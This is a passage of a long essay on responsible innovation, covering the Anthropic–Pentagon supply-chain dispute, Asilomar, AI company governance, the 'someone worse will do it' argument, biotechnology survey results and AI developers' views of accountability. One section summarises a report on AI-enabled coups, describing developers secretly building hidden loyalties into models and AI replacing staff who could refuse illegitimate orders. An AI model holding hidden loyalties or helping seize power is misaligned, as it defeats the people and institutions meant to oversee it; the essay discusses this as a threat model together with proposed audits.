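The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts, but a permanent injunction from the California court still blocks the other designation and related measures (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the department "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit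 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

### Checking power or exercising it?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) makes a more careful version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product that the armed forces depend on. Voters also have no say over who runs Anthropic. A company that decides a law is out of date and writes a stricter rule into its contracts is doing some of the legislature's work.

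Winning an election does not entitle a government to every product it wants on its own terms. An architect may refuse to design a prison, and the government can hire another. The architect's power becomes more like a veto if no other architect can do the work, or if the architect designs the prison but keeps a key. Keeping such a limit secret would be worse, because the government could not plan around it.

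Anthropic stated its limits openly, and Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers. It is less clear whether Anthropic kept any technical control over its models after delivery. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the department had it. The usage limits were purely contractual. Yet the appeals court's majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude, and Fortune (2026) also reported that the company had built safeguards into its models. These accounts are compatible, because a model can still refuse tasks after its developer has lost access to it. The department tests each model before approving it, so it can discover such refusals in advance.

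Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies. But if officers had to call a company during an operation, its executives would be exercising power over that operation, however good their reasons. A fixed limit that both sides know in advance is much easier to defend.

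On the whole, Anthropic's refusal looks more like a check on power, because the department could buy from someone else. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A company whose models had no substitute would find the same refusal harder to justify. An innovator who wants to be free to refuse a government therefore has a reason not to become indispensable.

### Giving up a capability

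In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria antibiotic resistance that those bacteria did not have in nature. Scientists largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments.

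This is a rare case of researchers giving up a powerful new technique before anyone made them. In some ways it was also an easy case, because few laboratories could do the experiments, they depended heavily on public funding, and the pause lasted only months. The scientists also kept the authority to decide about the technique. Jack Stilgoe and David Guston cite critics who argue that the meeting limited the debate to health and safety and overlooked who would own and profit from the technology. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

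Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed giving up much more in a 2000 essay in *Wired*. He called for "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge, and cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differed from earlier dangers because their products might copy themselves and because small groups might be able to use these technologies without rare materials or large factories.

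That precedent supports Joy's case less than it seems to. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. The United States could keep its promise at little risk because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. A company or country that thinks a technology will decide who is most powerful would find it much harder to stop while others continued. Joy wanted inspections to verify compliance, but the inspectors would need access to laboratories and companies all over the world. Any organisation able to stop people from pursuing knowledge would itself be very powerful.

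### Companies that limit themselves

AI companies have tried to limit their own power without giving up the technology. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In its 2018 charter, it promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, though OpenAI would judge for itself whether a project qualified.

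In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take outside investment but capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and any further profit would go to OpenAI's non-profit. A cap this high would matter only if OpenAI became enormously valuable, which is also when investors would most want to remove it. OpenAI removed the cap when it reorganised in October 2025. The non-profit kept the right to appoint the company's directors and received about 26% of the shares. If the company's value rises by $100 billion, the non-profit gains about $26 billion, assuming its share stays the same. Under the old arrangement, it would have received everything above the investors' limits.

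The right to appoint directors may also be weaker than it looks. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and Altman returned within days under a largely new board. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him, but they could not run the company without its staff.

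Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to elect a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. However, when Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The company's move to list its shares in 2026 makes that provision more important, because investors who bought shares for profit may not want directors who would give up some of that profit. The trust's strength therefore depends partly on who holds the votes that could override it.

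Both structures limit who controls the company but not how powerful it may become. A responsible board can still oversee a dangerous concentration of power, and a later board may be less responsible.

### If rulers no longer need people

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes one version of this danger. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop them. The report argues that AI systems able to do these people's work would remove that protection. A head of state could replace staff with systems that obeyed only him. A developer could secretly build loyalty to itself into a model that the army later adopted. Or a few people at a leading company could keep the best AI capabilities for planning and cyber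 attacks to themselves.

The argument is about systems more capable and more widely trusted than those armed forces use today, and past coups can't show how likely its scenario is. But it explains why refusing to yield might not be enough. Rotblat's departure did not stop the bomb even though the project needed thousands of people, and one person's refusal would matter even less if a project needed only twenty.

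Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, as a conscientious officer would. But a company could train its model to refuse everyone except the company itself. They therefore want outsiders to audit models for hidden loyalties, and companies to share powerful capabilities with several institutions that can watch one another. Under these proposals, innovators would both resist illegitimate orders and give up exclusive control.

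### "Someone worse will do it"

Innovators often answer demands for refusal by saying that someone worse would take their place. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and probably push the research further. By accepting, George could support his family and slow the work down. The argument for accepting needs several premises:

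1. If George refuses, someone else will do the work.
2. That person would do it in a more harmful way.
3. George will keep enough influence to do it less harmfully.
4. His refusal would have no other good effects.
5. Only the consequences matter.

Whether George would reduce the expected harm by accepting the job depends on how likely a replacement is and how much influence George would have. Suppose a weapon would cause 60 units of harm if he worked on it, 100 if a replacement did, and none if nobody did. If a replacement is certain, George prevents 40 units by accepting. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone else could do the work, the expected harm from refusing is 50, so he should refuse. Accepting is better only if that chance is above 60%. If his employer ignores his advice and the weapon causes 90 units of harm even with George there, the chance must be above 90%.

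A rich customer can often replace a supplier easily when several others can do the work, as the Pentagon did after losing Google and Anthropic. Finding a replacement is harder when only a few people have the skill. Even if the customer eventually finds one, the delay may give legislators time to act, which the calculation leaves out.

People also overestimate the influence they will keep. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 other Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition urging President Truman to consider his moral responsibilities before using the bomb, but it did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima. Many of them had joined the project for the same reason as Rotblat, but stayed after that reason no longer applied. Anyone who relies on the replacement argument should keep checking whether the feared replacement still exists.

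In a competitive industry, founders who build a technology because someone worse otherwise would can help create the danger they fear. OpenAI's founders worried about Google controlling advanced AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Each group could reasonably believe that a careful developer was better than a careless one, but each also added a competitor, which gave the others a reason to hurry. Their presence may also have done good if rivals copied their safety practices, but a founder who counts only the harm a worse company would do ignores the effects of adding another competitor.

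Arkin made a more modest version of this argument. He thought armies would almost inevitably adopt autonomous weapons, so he tried to build the existing laws of war into them. He also argued that robots could behave better than human soldiers, some of whom abused civilians or failed to report war crimes. His position is strongest if armies would use autonomous weapons without his work and if they adopt his safeguards. It is weaker if his work persuades a hesitant government that such weapons are now acceptable, because it would then have helped cause the adoption he thought almost inevitable.

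Williams himself objected to the last premise. He thought that a theory which tells George to take the job ignores his integrity if it gives no special weight to the fact that George would be the one making the weapons. Most people would agree in an extreme case, since a hired killer can't excuse himself by pointing out that his client could easily have hired someone else. The replacement argument can show that refusing would achieve little, but it doesn't free the person who accepts from responsibility for what they then do. It is more convincing when someone stays to do protective work than when they do the harmful work themselves.

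### Resigning or staying

An employee who has decided not to take part can leave quietly, leave and explain why, or stay and object. Christine Peterson told Ubois that "whistle blowing doesn't work". She imagined someone in a laboratory that handles carbon nanotubes unsafely. Going to the media would probably end that person's career, but joining the International Council on Nanotechnology, which had just studied the industry's practices, might improve the whole field. Her advice suits a problem that many companies share and want to solve, but is much less suited to a deliberately concealed danger, because a professional body can do little about a hazard that nobody is allowed to report to it.

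The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and objecting "voice" in a 1970 book. Managers can tell from an exit that something is wrong, but not necessarily what. Voice can explain the problem but is easier to ignore, though it becomes stronger when managers believe the person might leave. Hirschman also noticed that officials who disagree with a terrible policy may stay because they think their influence matters most when things are at their worst. That reasoning can keep someone in a job indefinitely.

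Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the agreements the following month, OpenAI said it would not enforce them and released former employees from them. In June he and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Kokotajlo's refusal helped free former employees from the agreements, largely because he could speak about it. Rotblat had agreed not to explain his departure, so his colleagues could not learn from it at the time.

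Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She objected that OpenAI had not thought enough about surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons that act without human authorisation. Other employees at OpenAI and Google stayed in their jobs and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Their brief gave a rival's argument the support of people who understood the technology, and by staying they remained in a position to object again.

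Collective action generally gives employees more influence than individual resignation, as it did at Google in 2018. But the OpenAI employees who threatened to leave in 2023 used the same kind of influence to defeat a board that was supposed to restrain the company. Employees at AI companies often own shares in them, so they could lose money if a board chooses caution over growth.

Peterson's warning about careers also matters less where the law protects people who speak up. A California law passed in 2025 protects certain employees of frontier AI developers who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee with evidence of a specific danger can use these protections before deciding whether to resign. They are less useful to someone who believes the company is following every rule but becoming too powerful.

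## Do scientists, companies, officials and campaigners mean the same thing?

Ubois's thirteen interviewees are too few to show which professions hold which definition. *Responsible innovation in biotechnology* (Roberts, Herkert and Kuzma, 2020) surveyed 104 people in North Carolina whose work involved agricultural or environmental biotechnology. Participants from companies, trade bodies, universities, government and campaign groups rated the four dimensions of responsible innovation: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness.

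These dimensions only partly match the four definitions. Inclusion and responsiveness together come close to the stakeholder-engagement definition, and anticipation is the part of the downstream-effects definition that an innovator can act on in advance. Roberts and colleagues did not ask whether biotechnology was the best use of its funding or whether innovators should refuse power, so their results mainly show who accepts that outsiders should have a say.

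Agricultural biotechnology is a hard test of that idea. Genetically modified varieties already made up nearly 90% of commodity crops on the American market, and companies and campaigners had spent decades fighting over them in the press and the courts.

### Agreement in principle

Roberts and colleagues held 14 focus groups in May 2016 and May 2017, three for each sector except the campaigners, who had two. Everyone in a group came from the same sector, and each discussion lasted about an hour and a half. Participants filled in an online survey about a week before their group met. The moderators began with some general questions about responsibility, then showed participants how scholars define the four dimensions, adding that they were not recommending these definitions. Participants then took the same survey again.

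For each dimension, the survey paired a general principle with one way of putting it into practice. People rated every statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Dimension | Principle | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | More public participation makes for better biotechnology policy | Innovators should consult consumer and environmental groups during research and development |
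| Reflexivity | It is important to reflect on the purposes, motives and uncertainties behind biotechnology products | Social scientists, risk analysts and ethicists should take part from an early stage |
| Anticipation | It is important to consider possible social and environmental effects when planning research | At least 10% of public funding for biotechnology research should go to its environmental, social, legal and ethical implications |
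| Responsiveness | Innovation should respond to changes in public attitudes or values | It should respond even if that means delaying, changing or ending a project |

The practices test what people will accept better than the principles do, because anyone can agree with the principles without giving anything up, while the practices would take time, money or authority away from somebody.

In the first survey, every sector's average for every principle was neutral or positive. The sectors agreed most with anticipation and reflexivity, and were closer to neutral on inclusion and responsiveness. Their averages differed by up to 0.9 points, but opinions varied so much within each sector that no difference was statistically significant. (A difference is significant here if one that large would appear less than 5% of the time between groups that did not really differ.) About 110 people from the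 same region answered the same eight questions, rating the principles 5.5 on average and the practices 4.9.

### Disagreement about practice

The table shows how far industry and academics fell below the campaigners in the second survey. An asterisk marks a significant difference.

| Dimension | Industry, principle | Industry, practice | Academics, principle | Academics, practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
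| Inclusion | 2.04* | 1.66* | 0.71 | 1.48* |
| Reflexivity | 1.11* | 2.34* | 0.60 | 1.57* |
| Anticipation | 1.40* | 3.15* | 1.01 | 1.85* |
| Responsiveness | 1.87* | 2.28* | 1.48* | 2.14* |

The gap of 3.15 points over research funding is very large, since three points separate "strongly agree" from the neutral midpoint. Roberts and colleagues chose 10% as an ambitious but realistic share. It would have been roughly two to ten times what earlier American programmes, such as the Human Genome Project, spent on similar research. Companies had rated the principle of anticipation favourably in the first survey, so industry's low score here does not show that they were indifferent to downstream effects. Someone can worry about a crop's effects on wild plants and still think that 10% is too much, or that the money should go to safety tests rather than ethicists.

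For industry, inclusion was the only dimension on which the gap was smaller in practice than in principle. The practice was only to consult campaigners, which on Arnstein's ladder leaves innovators free to ignore what they hear. The principle was that more participation makes policy better, which companies may have found harder to accept than consultation. The practice for responsiveness, by contrast, meant accepting that public opinion could end a project. In the second survey, academics were further from the campaigners on this practice than on any other.

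Trade bodies never differed significantly from industry. That is unsurprising, because many of them represent biotechnology companies or farmers who grow genetically modified crops.

Government officials gave some of the highest scores, although Roberts and colleagues had expected them to agree with companies and universities, because all three had worked closely for decades to turn research into economic growth. The officials' scores never differed significantly from those of the campaigners or the academics. On the 10% rule, for example, their average in the second survey was 0.82 points below the campaigners' and 1.03 above the academics'. It is therefore safer to say that officials disagreed with industry than that they sided with campaigners.

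These officials also had no prominent role in the national regulation of genetically modified crops. Kuzma's earlier research with Zahra Meghani had found a bias towards industry in federal agencies that did. A survey of federal regulators might have shown government views closer to those of the companies.

### What people objected to

Participants from every group except the campaigners distinguished basic research, which seeks general knowledge, from applied research, which seeks a use for it. Many thought that outsiders should have a say only in applied research. "It's the commercialization maybe we should be talking about not the research," one academic said. A trade body representative feared that if universities had to share their mistakes with critics, the critics would drive research away.

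Another objection was that the public does not know enough. One industry participant said that nobody would want their opinion on quantum theory, and that only informed people should help decide about innovation. Roberts and colleagues reply that people who make this argument rarely say how much knowledge would be enough, and that they overlook other kinds of knowledge. A farmer does not need to understand gene editing to know whether she can afford to buy new seed every year. The objection is stronger when the question is technical, such as how far pollen from a new crop will travel.

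Companies also worried about who would speak for the public. One participant said a minority can make itself appear much larger than it is, which is close to Christine Peterson's complaint about public meetings. The survey's recommended practice for inclusion is to consult campaign groups rather than a random sample of citizens, which does little to address this worry.

One academic said that researchers who describe the risks of their work as fully as its benefits will not get money from the government, foundations or investors. Such a researcher may agree with responsible innovation and still be unable to practise it. Campaigners also blamed money, and one wanted an independent authority powerful enough to balance the influence of profit. People in all five sectors, including the one that liked responsible innovation most, doubted that it would work as scholars described it.

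Officials disagreed among themselves about responsiveness, which the averages don't show. One argued that people who hold different views about the status of an embryo have to live together, so innovators should accommodate those views. Another thought the market already made companies responsive, because nobody would buy a product that offended public values. A third warned that constantly changing rules would be a nightmare for innovators.

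### Did the definitions drive people apart?

Comparing five sectors in pairs gives ten comparisons per statement, or 40 across four statements. In the first survey, none of the 40 comparisons on principles was significant, and eight of those on practices were. In the second, eight comparisons on principles and fourteen on practices were significant. Industry's average fell on all four principles and the campaigners' average rose on all four, while no other sector's average moved in the same direction on all four.

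Academics moved away from the campaigners on the four practices more than industry did. Industry already scored far below the campaigners on most of them before the discussion. On ending or changing projects in response to public opinion, academics scored 1.13 points below the campaigners before the discussion, which was not a significant gap, and 2.14 points below afterwards. Their gap on each of the other three practices grew by at least 0.6 points.

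Roberts and colleagues suggest that the scholars' definitions may have polarised people. This is plausible, because "responsiveness" sounds uncontroversial, but its definition includes the ability to change a project's direction, which one industry participant objected to. If they are right, some people in the first survey agreed with the terms without knowing how scholars defined them, and agreement weakened once they learned the definitions.

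But participants spent only 10 to 20 minutes on the definitions and more than an hour talking to people in the same sector. Social psychologists have known since the 1960s that like-minded people often hold stronger views after a discussion. Academics may have left their group more sceptical simply because they had heard other academics' complaints. Researchers could separate these explanations by having some groups talk for the same length of time without seeing the definitions.

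The study has other limitations. All the participants came from one region, and Roberts and colleagues found many of them through their own contacts and those contacts' acquaintances. They had trouble recruiting campaigners, so they also invited people from organic farming and general environmental groups, who may have thought less about biotechnology than specialist campaigners would have. Each practice was also only one of several that could have followed from its principle. A company that rejected the 10% rule might have welcomed a smaller fund or a public register of risks.

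Still, the split between principle and practice has appeared elsewhere. Roberts and colleagues cite interviews in which Canadian health innovators worried that including more people would slow them down, and others in which European researchers worried about public ignorance, cost and the loss of scientific autonomy. The gaps in other places may not be the same size as those in North Carolina.

### Four views of science's responsibility

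Two researchers in Copenhagen studied how people define responsibility in their own writing, whereas surveys show how people respond to someone else's definition. They searched academic databases for articles published between 1960 and 2011 and analysed 263 that argued for some way of governing science. They sorted the arguments into four views, based on whether scientists or outsiders should regulate science and whether the regulation should concern how scientists work or what their work produces. The last column of the table, which is not from their study, matches each view to one of Ubois's definitions.

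| View | Who regulates what | What responsible scientists do | Closest definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demarcation | Scientists regulate how they work | Use honest, rigorous methods and keep outside interests away from their findings | Refusal of power |
| Reflexivity | Scientists regulate what they produce | Consider where their research may lead and what problems it may cause or solve | Downstream effects |
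| Contribution | Outsiders regulate what scientists produce | Deliver the knowledge and technology that society wants | Resource allocation |
| Integration | Outsiders help regulate how scientists work | Set goals and develop knowledge together with other people | Stakeholder engagement |

None of these matches is perfect. Writers who favour demarcation worry mostly about fraud, such as invented data, which Ubois's four definitions do not cover. They resemble Chapela and Arkin in wanting to keep outside interests from influencing results. But demarcation can also support the other version of refusing power. The British biologist Lewis Wolpert argued in 1989 that asking scientists to take on wider social responsibilities would give power to people who were neither trained nor competent to use it. He thought the decision whether to build an atomic bomb did not belong to scientists. A scientist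 who follows this advice gives up both power over and responsibility for how society uses research, as the engineers do in Verganti's account.

Supporters of reflexivity, such as Heather Douglas, want scientists to foresee the effects of their work. They recommend more ethics education and self-awareness, but seldom say in detail how scientists should put this into practice. They also leave the judgement to scientists, while under the downstream-effects definition, innovators must answer to the people they harm. A scientist could satisfy the reflexivity view by reflecting carefully on a risk and deciding to accept it, without compensating anyone.

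The contribution view and the resource-allocation definition both hold that research should be useful, but they differ on who decides. Michael Polanyi could have accepted the resource-allocation definition but not outside control of research. People who hold the contribution view also disagree about what society wants. Some stress economic growth and others democratic control, which can conflict if the public dislikes a profitable technology.

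Integration is the closest match, although some of its supporters go further than Ubois did. They want the goals themselves to emerge from discussion between scientists and others, and they accept that some research may have to stop.

The researchers in Copenhagen deliberately made no distinction between articles by scientists, social scientists and journal editors. They did not report how many articles supported each view, and a single article could support more than one. Their work shows which arguments were available to scientists over half a century, but not which professions used them.

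### Responsibility in the laboratory

The same two researchers later worked with a third to find out what scientists thought responsibility meant in their own jobs. They interviewed 29 research leaders in nanotechnology and synthetic biology, of whom ten were in Denmark, eight in Britain and eleven in the United States. One of the three also observed a Danish laboratory and an American one, spending ten weeks in each.

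Most of the scientists either did not know about the policy of responsible innovation or thought it had little to do with them. One told the visiting researchers that "nothing really responsible goes on here", which they took to mean that the laboratory's standards were already so high that nobody needed to discuss them. Others heard the word "responsibility" as an accusation or a demand for more paperwork.

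But the scientists recognised many duties. They checked one another's experiments because they thought society depended on trustworthy results. Group leaders felt responsible for their students' careers and for bringing in enough money to keep everybody employed. People reused pipettes and plastic containers to save money. This was a careful use of scarce resources, but they did it to keep the group going, whereas the resource-allocation definition requires directing talent to the most deserving problem.

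Many scientists also accepted that the public had a right to influence publicly funded research. The American laboratory had asked people to comment on a diagnostic device it was developing. After one woman said she was afraid of needles, the scientists began to consider testing saliva instead of blood. They were proud of having listened to the public, but a company might have done the same to make its product easier to sell. The woman influenced how the device worked, but nobody seems to have asked her whether the laboratory should be working on a diagnostic device at all.

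These scientists already felt answerable to their colleagues, employees and funders, so dismissing the policy did not mean they rejected responsibility. Under the policy, they were also expected to answer to strangers, with little in return. Their grants and careers depended on results and publications, while public engagement took time and seldom earned them credit.

### Food researchers and technology companies

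Publicly funded scientists may not be typical innovators, so it helps to look at projects and companies nearer the market. *Conceptualizing Responsibility in Food Research and Innovation* (2021) draws on interviews by University of Surrey researchers with 32 people across Europe. The interviewees worked on meat grown from animal cells, new methods of breeding potatoes, or an approach to obesity that encourages people to accept their weight. The paper describes four overlapping ideas of responsibility, which it calls accountability, impact, reflexivity and responsiveness.

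They distinguished these ideas by asking whom the researcher is responsible to, whether people should judge the process or its results, whether the researcher must involve society, and whether the judgement comes before or after the event. The answers can vary, as in the potato project, whose scientists were developing potatoes that grow from true seed, which is much lighter and easier to transport than the tubers farmers normally plant. Someone who cares most about impact would ask whether farmers grow more food, while someone more concerned with responsiveness might ask whether the project would change course if farmers objected to a patent on the seed.

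The Surrey researchers chose projects that had some public funding and whose teams had already recognised a need to involve society, so their interviewees were probably more sympathetic to responsible innovation than most people in the food industry. They also cite an earlier study of how 300 people in the European Union judged food research. In that study, civil society groups and public bodies cared whether decisions followed a fair process, while companies considered governance legitimate if it achieved its aims, by whatever process. There, as in North Carolina, government and campaigners had more in common with each other than with business.

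Companies did not all think alike. *Innovating Responsibly in ICT for Ageing* (Chatfield, Iatridis and colleagues, 2017) reports on 30 interviews in eleven European countries with people at information technology companies that made products to help older people stay healthy and independent. Some interviewees had serious concerns about adopting responsible innovation, because a company has to consider the economic cost of everything it does. Others worked for companies that had found their own ways to balance profit with doing good.

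A company that makes alarms for people who fall at home has a commercial reason to ask older customers what they need, but less reason to ask whether the alarm will encourage families to visit less often. Chatfield and colleagues point out that software is especially hard to judge in advance, because people can adapt it to many uses and developers build on code that others wrote. Even a company that accepts the downstream-effects definition may be unable to trace a particular harm to its own decisions.

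The interviewees had agreed to talk about responsibility for up to an hour, and they could veto publication of any part of the interview. Companies with no interest in the subject were probably less likely to take part. Chatfield and colleagues' findings are good evidence that some firms can combine profit with responsible innovation, but they cannot show how many do.

### Why the groups differ

Self-interest explains some of this pattern. Campaigners would gain influence if companies had to consult them, while companies would lose time and perhaps a patent race. Self-interest also helps to explain why people supported principles more than practices, since agreeing with a principle requires no sacrifice. But it does not easily explain the answers about the 10% rule. The money would have come out of public research budgets, on which academics depend much more than companies do. Yet industry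 rated the rule lower than academics did, by 1.69 points in the first survey and 1.31 in the second. Companies may have had a less direct interest in opposing the rule, if they feared that the research would produce new reasons to delay their products.

Where people work between discovery and use affects whom they hold responsible. Academics tended to say that responsibility begins when a company commercialises their work. A company can reply that it sells only what regulators allow and customers want. Each is partly right, and this is how participants experience the problem of many hands. The academics' argument is weaker here than it would be for pure mathematicians, however, because Roberts and colleagues had recruited people whose research was applied or at least inspired by a practical use. Position also doesn't explain why the trade bodies agreed with industry, since they neither discover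 anything nor sell biotechnology products.

Control fits the survey better. The groups that objected most when the practice could end a project were companies and academics, who would have had to give up some authority over their projects. Officials and campaigners did not run such projects, so they had no comparable authority to lose. However, some researchers objected because they had too little control. A scientist whose grant specifies what she must deliver in three years cannot promise to change direction if the public asks her to. Funders could meet her objection by allowing such changes in the grant, but that would not satisfy a company that did not want anyone else to decide.

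Professional training probably influences what people notice. Natural scientists learn to give weight to technical evidence, and many participants doubted that people without it could contribute. Roberts and colleagues also cite interviews in Norway and Denmark in which scientists who study the safety of nanomaterials talked about responsibility mainly as laboratory safety, research ethics and waste disposal, all of which scientists learn about in training. But company scientists and university scientists often have similar degrees, so training alone probably doesn't explain the large difference between them over the 10% rule.

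Political values matter too. Among the roughly 110 people in North Carolina, those who believed more strongly that society should share wealth and power equally were more favourable to both the principles and the practices. Age, gender, race, education and income made no significant difference. Even after the analysis accounted for their values, people in industry and trade bodies were less favourable to the practices, though not to the principles, so their jobs seem to matter as well.

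On this evidence, control and self-interest explain most of the resistance to particular practices, while training and position better explain what people think responsibility is about. A single survey cannot fully separate these causes, because people choose their jobs and then learn from them. Researchers could learn more by following people who change employers. If a university biologist's support for the 10% rule fell in the two years after she joined a seed company, her scientific training could not be the reason. If her support was already low before she moved, people with her views may be more likely to take such jobs.

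## What do AI developers and the public count as responsible?

Researchers have rarely asked AI developers what responsibility means to them. They mostly ask which risks worry developers or which values an AI system should have, so we usually have to infer developers' definitions of responsibility from the answers.

### What researchers wrote about their own papers

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest meetings of AI researchers, asked authors to describe the wider effects of their work, including "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure". For *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) read preprints of 35 accepted papers and looked for recurring themes in these statements.

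They repeatedly found authors who left ethics to the engineers and users who would apply the research. One team wrote that whether its work did good or harm "really depends on the motivation of the users". Another called its work "theoretical and conceptual in nature and so is its likely current broader impact". Some authors treated only war or mass disaster as harm, and some used the statement as a sales pitch. Others took more trouble, and one paper warned that its method could hurt people who earn money by labelling data online.

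Theorists often cannot know who will use their results, but Boyarskaya and colleagues point out that general-purpose tools can carry the assumptions of their first use into later ones. Developers built early sentiment classifiers to judge whether product reviews were positive or negative. Other people later used such tools to predict suicidal intent. The developers might never have foreseen this use, but they could have said what kinds of text they had tested.

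The 35 papers were those online before a workshop deadline, and the review does not count how many showed each theme. The conference asked only about effects, so an author who thought her field was working on the wrong problems or should consult more people had no particular reason to say so.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist. In the 2025 version, authors still had to say whether their paper discussed possible harms to society, but they could answer "no" or "not applicable" if they explained why. In its guidelines, the conference told authors to mention a harmful use if their work led directly to it, as work on better image generators leads to convincing fakes. It did not expect the inventor of a general method for training neural networks to mention that the method would also help people train models that make fakes. The conference thus accepted part of the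 argument many authors had made in 2020.

### Someone else's module

Programmers usually divide large systems into modules, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, argue that this habit affects how developers think about harm. They interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects across four continents. Most acknowledged that AI could do harm but thought dealing with it was somebody else's job.

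Widder and Nafus give the example of a camera system that detects people at the edge of a power plant. The system might begin as a published research method, which open-source developers turn into a free model. A firm then retrains the model to work with the plant's cameras, and the plant's own staff may adapt it again. If the system mistakes a passer-by for an intruder, at least four groups contributed to the error.

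The interviewees did not work on this system but held similar positions in other chains. A researcher near the top of one chain had developed a general way to improve machine-learning models. He could think of no worrying use for it beyond the ways people can abuse any machine learning. Another interviewee compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer then uses to make gun barrels. He did not know how he could prevent harm, "because I didn't make the gun".

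In the middle, an engineer assembled machine-translation demonstrations from existing components. He knew the translations could be biased, but he expected the next engineer to know it too, and he thought the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible. Further down, the technical lead of a company that made virtual-reality software for the defence industry was glad to have programme managers between him and the users. His company did vet its customers, which the researcher at the top could not have done.

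Some of these excuses are better than others. The researcher had little control over later uses. But even without control over the client, the translation engineer could have tested his work for bias before releasing it, or at least told the next engineer that he had not.

Relying on someone else to check for faults is risky when everybody does it. Suppose four developers each have an independent 50% chance of checking for a particular fault. The chance that nobody checks is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each relies on the others and their individual chance of checking falls to 10%, the chance that nobody checks rises to 0.9⁴, or about 66%. This is the problem of many hands, made worse because each person believes the others are careful.

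Developers were less detached when they stepped outside their technical role. One found it hard to answer friends who asked whether his work helped drones kill people. Another learned from a company announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts for ethical reasons. He agreed with the decision but wished he could have taken part in it.

One engineer went further and helped stall a client's project, a system to track garment workers. She watched videos of people who worked from six in the morning until nine at night. The system would have recorded a worker who took a break as doing nothing. Nobody on the team wanted the project, so they gave it low priority until the client went away. They did this so quietly that their own managers may not have known, and the client could still hire another firm.

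Widder and Nafus found many of their interviewees through existing contacts and personal recommendations, and all but one identified as men. The interviews took place before chatbots made AI widely discussed. More recent work finds the same pattern. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes supply chains in which a harm becomes "nobody's fault", partly because firms keep too few records to trace where something went wrong. A machine-learning engineer in *No One to Blame* (2026) offers the excuse "I am just using someone else's component". That study also raises a newer problem, that AI agents can create further agents, so the chain may grow faster than anyone can trace it. However, some of this agreement is not fully independent. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), for example, cites Widder and Nafus for the claim that modules spread responsibility thinly.

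### Two proposals from Google

Some people inside AI companies want engineers to see ethics as part of their job. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023), in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*, describe more than 50 workshops they held with teams at Google. In their experience, individual engineers often care a great deal about the social effects of their work, but teams are used to weighing simplicity against efficiency and have much less practice at discussing moral trade-offs. Review boards tend to get involved only after a team has chosen what to build. An engineer may also keep quiet because she wrongly assumes her colleagues do not share her doubts.

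If that is right, interviews with individuals could make developers look more willing to take responsibility than their teams are in practice. But Lange and colleagues were arguing for their method, and they did not present evidence that the workshops changed any products.

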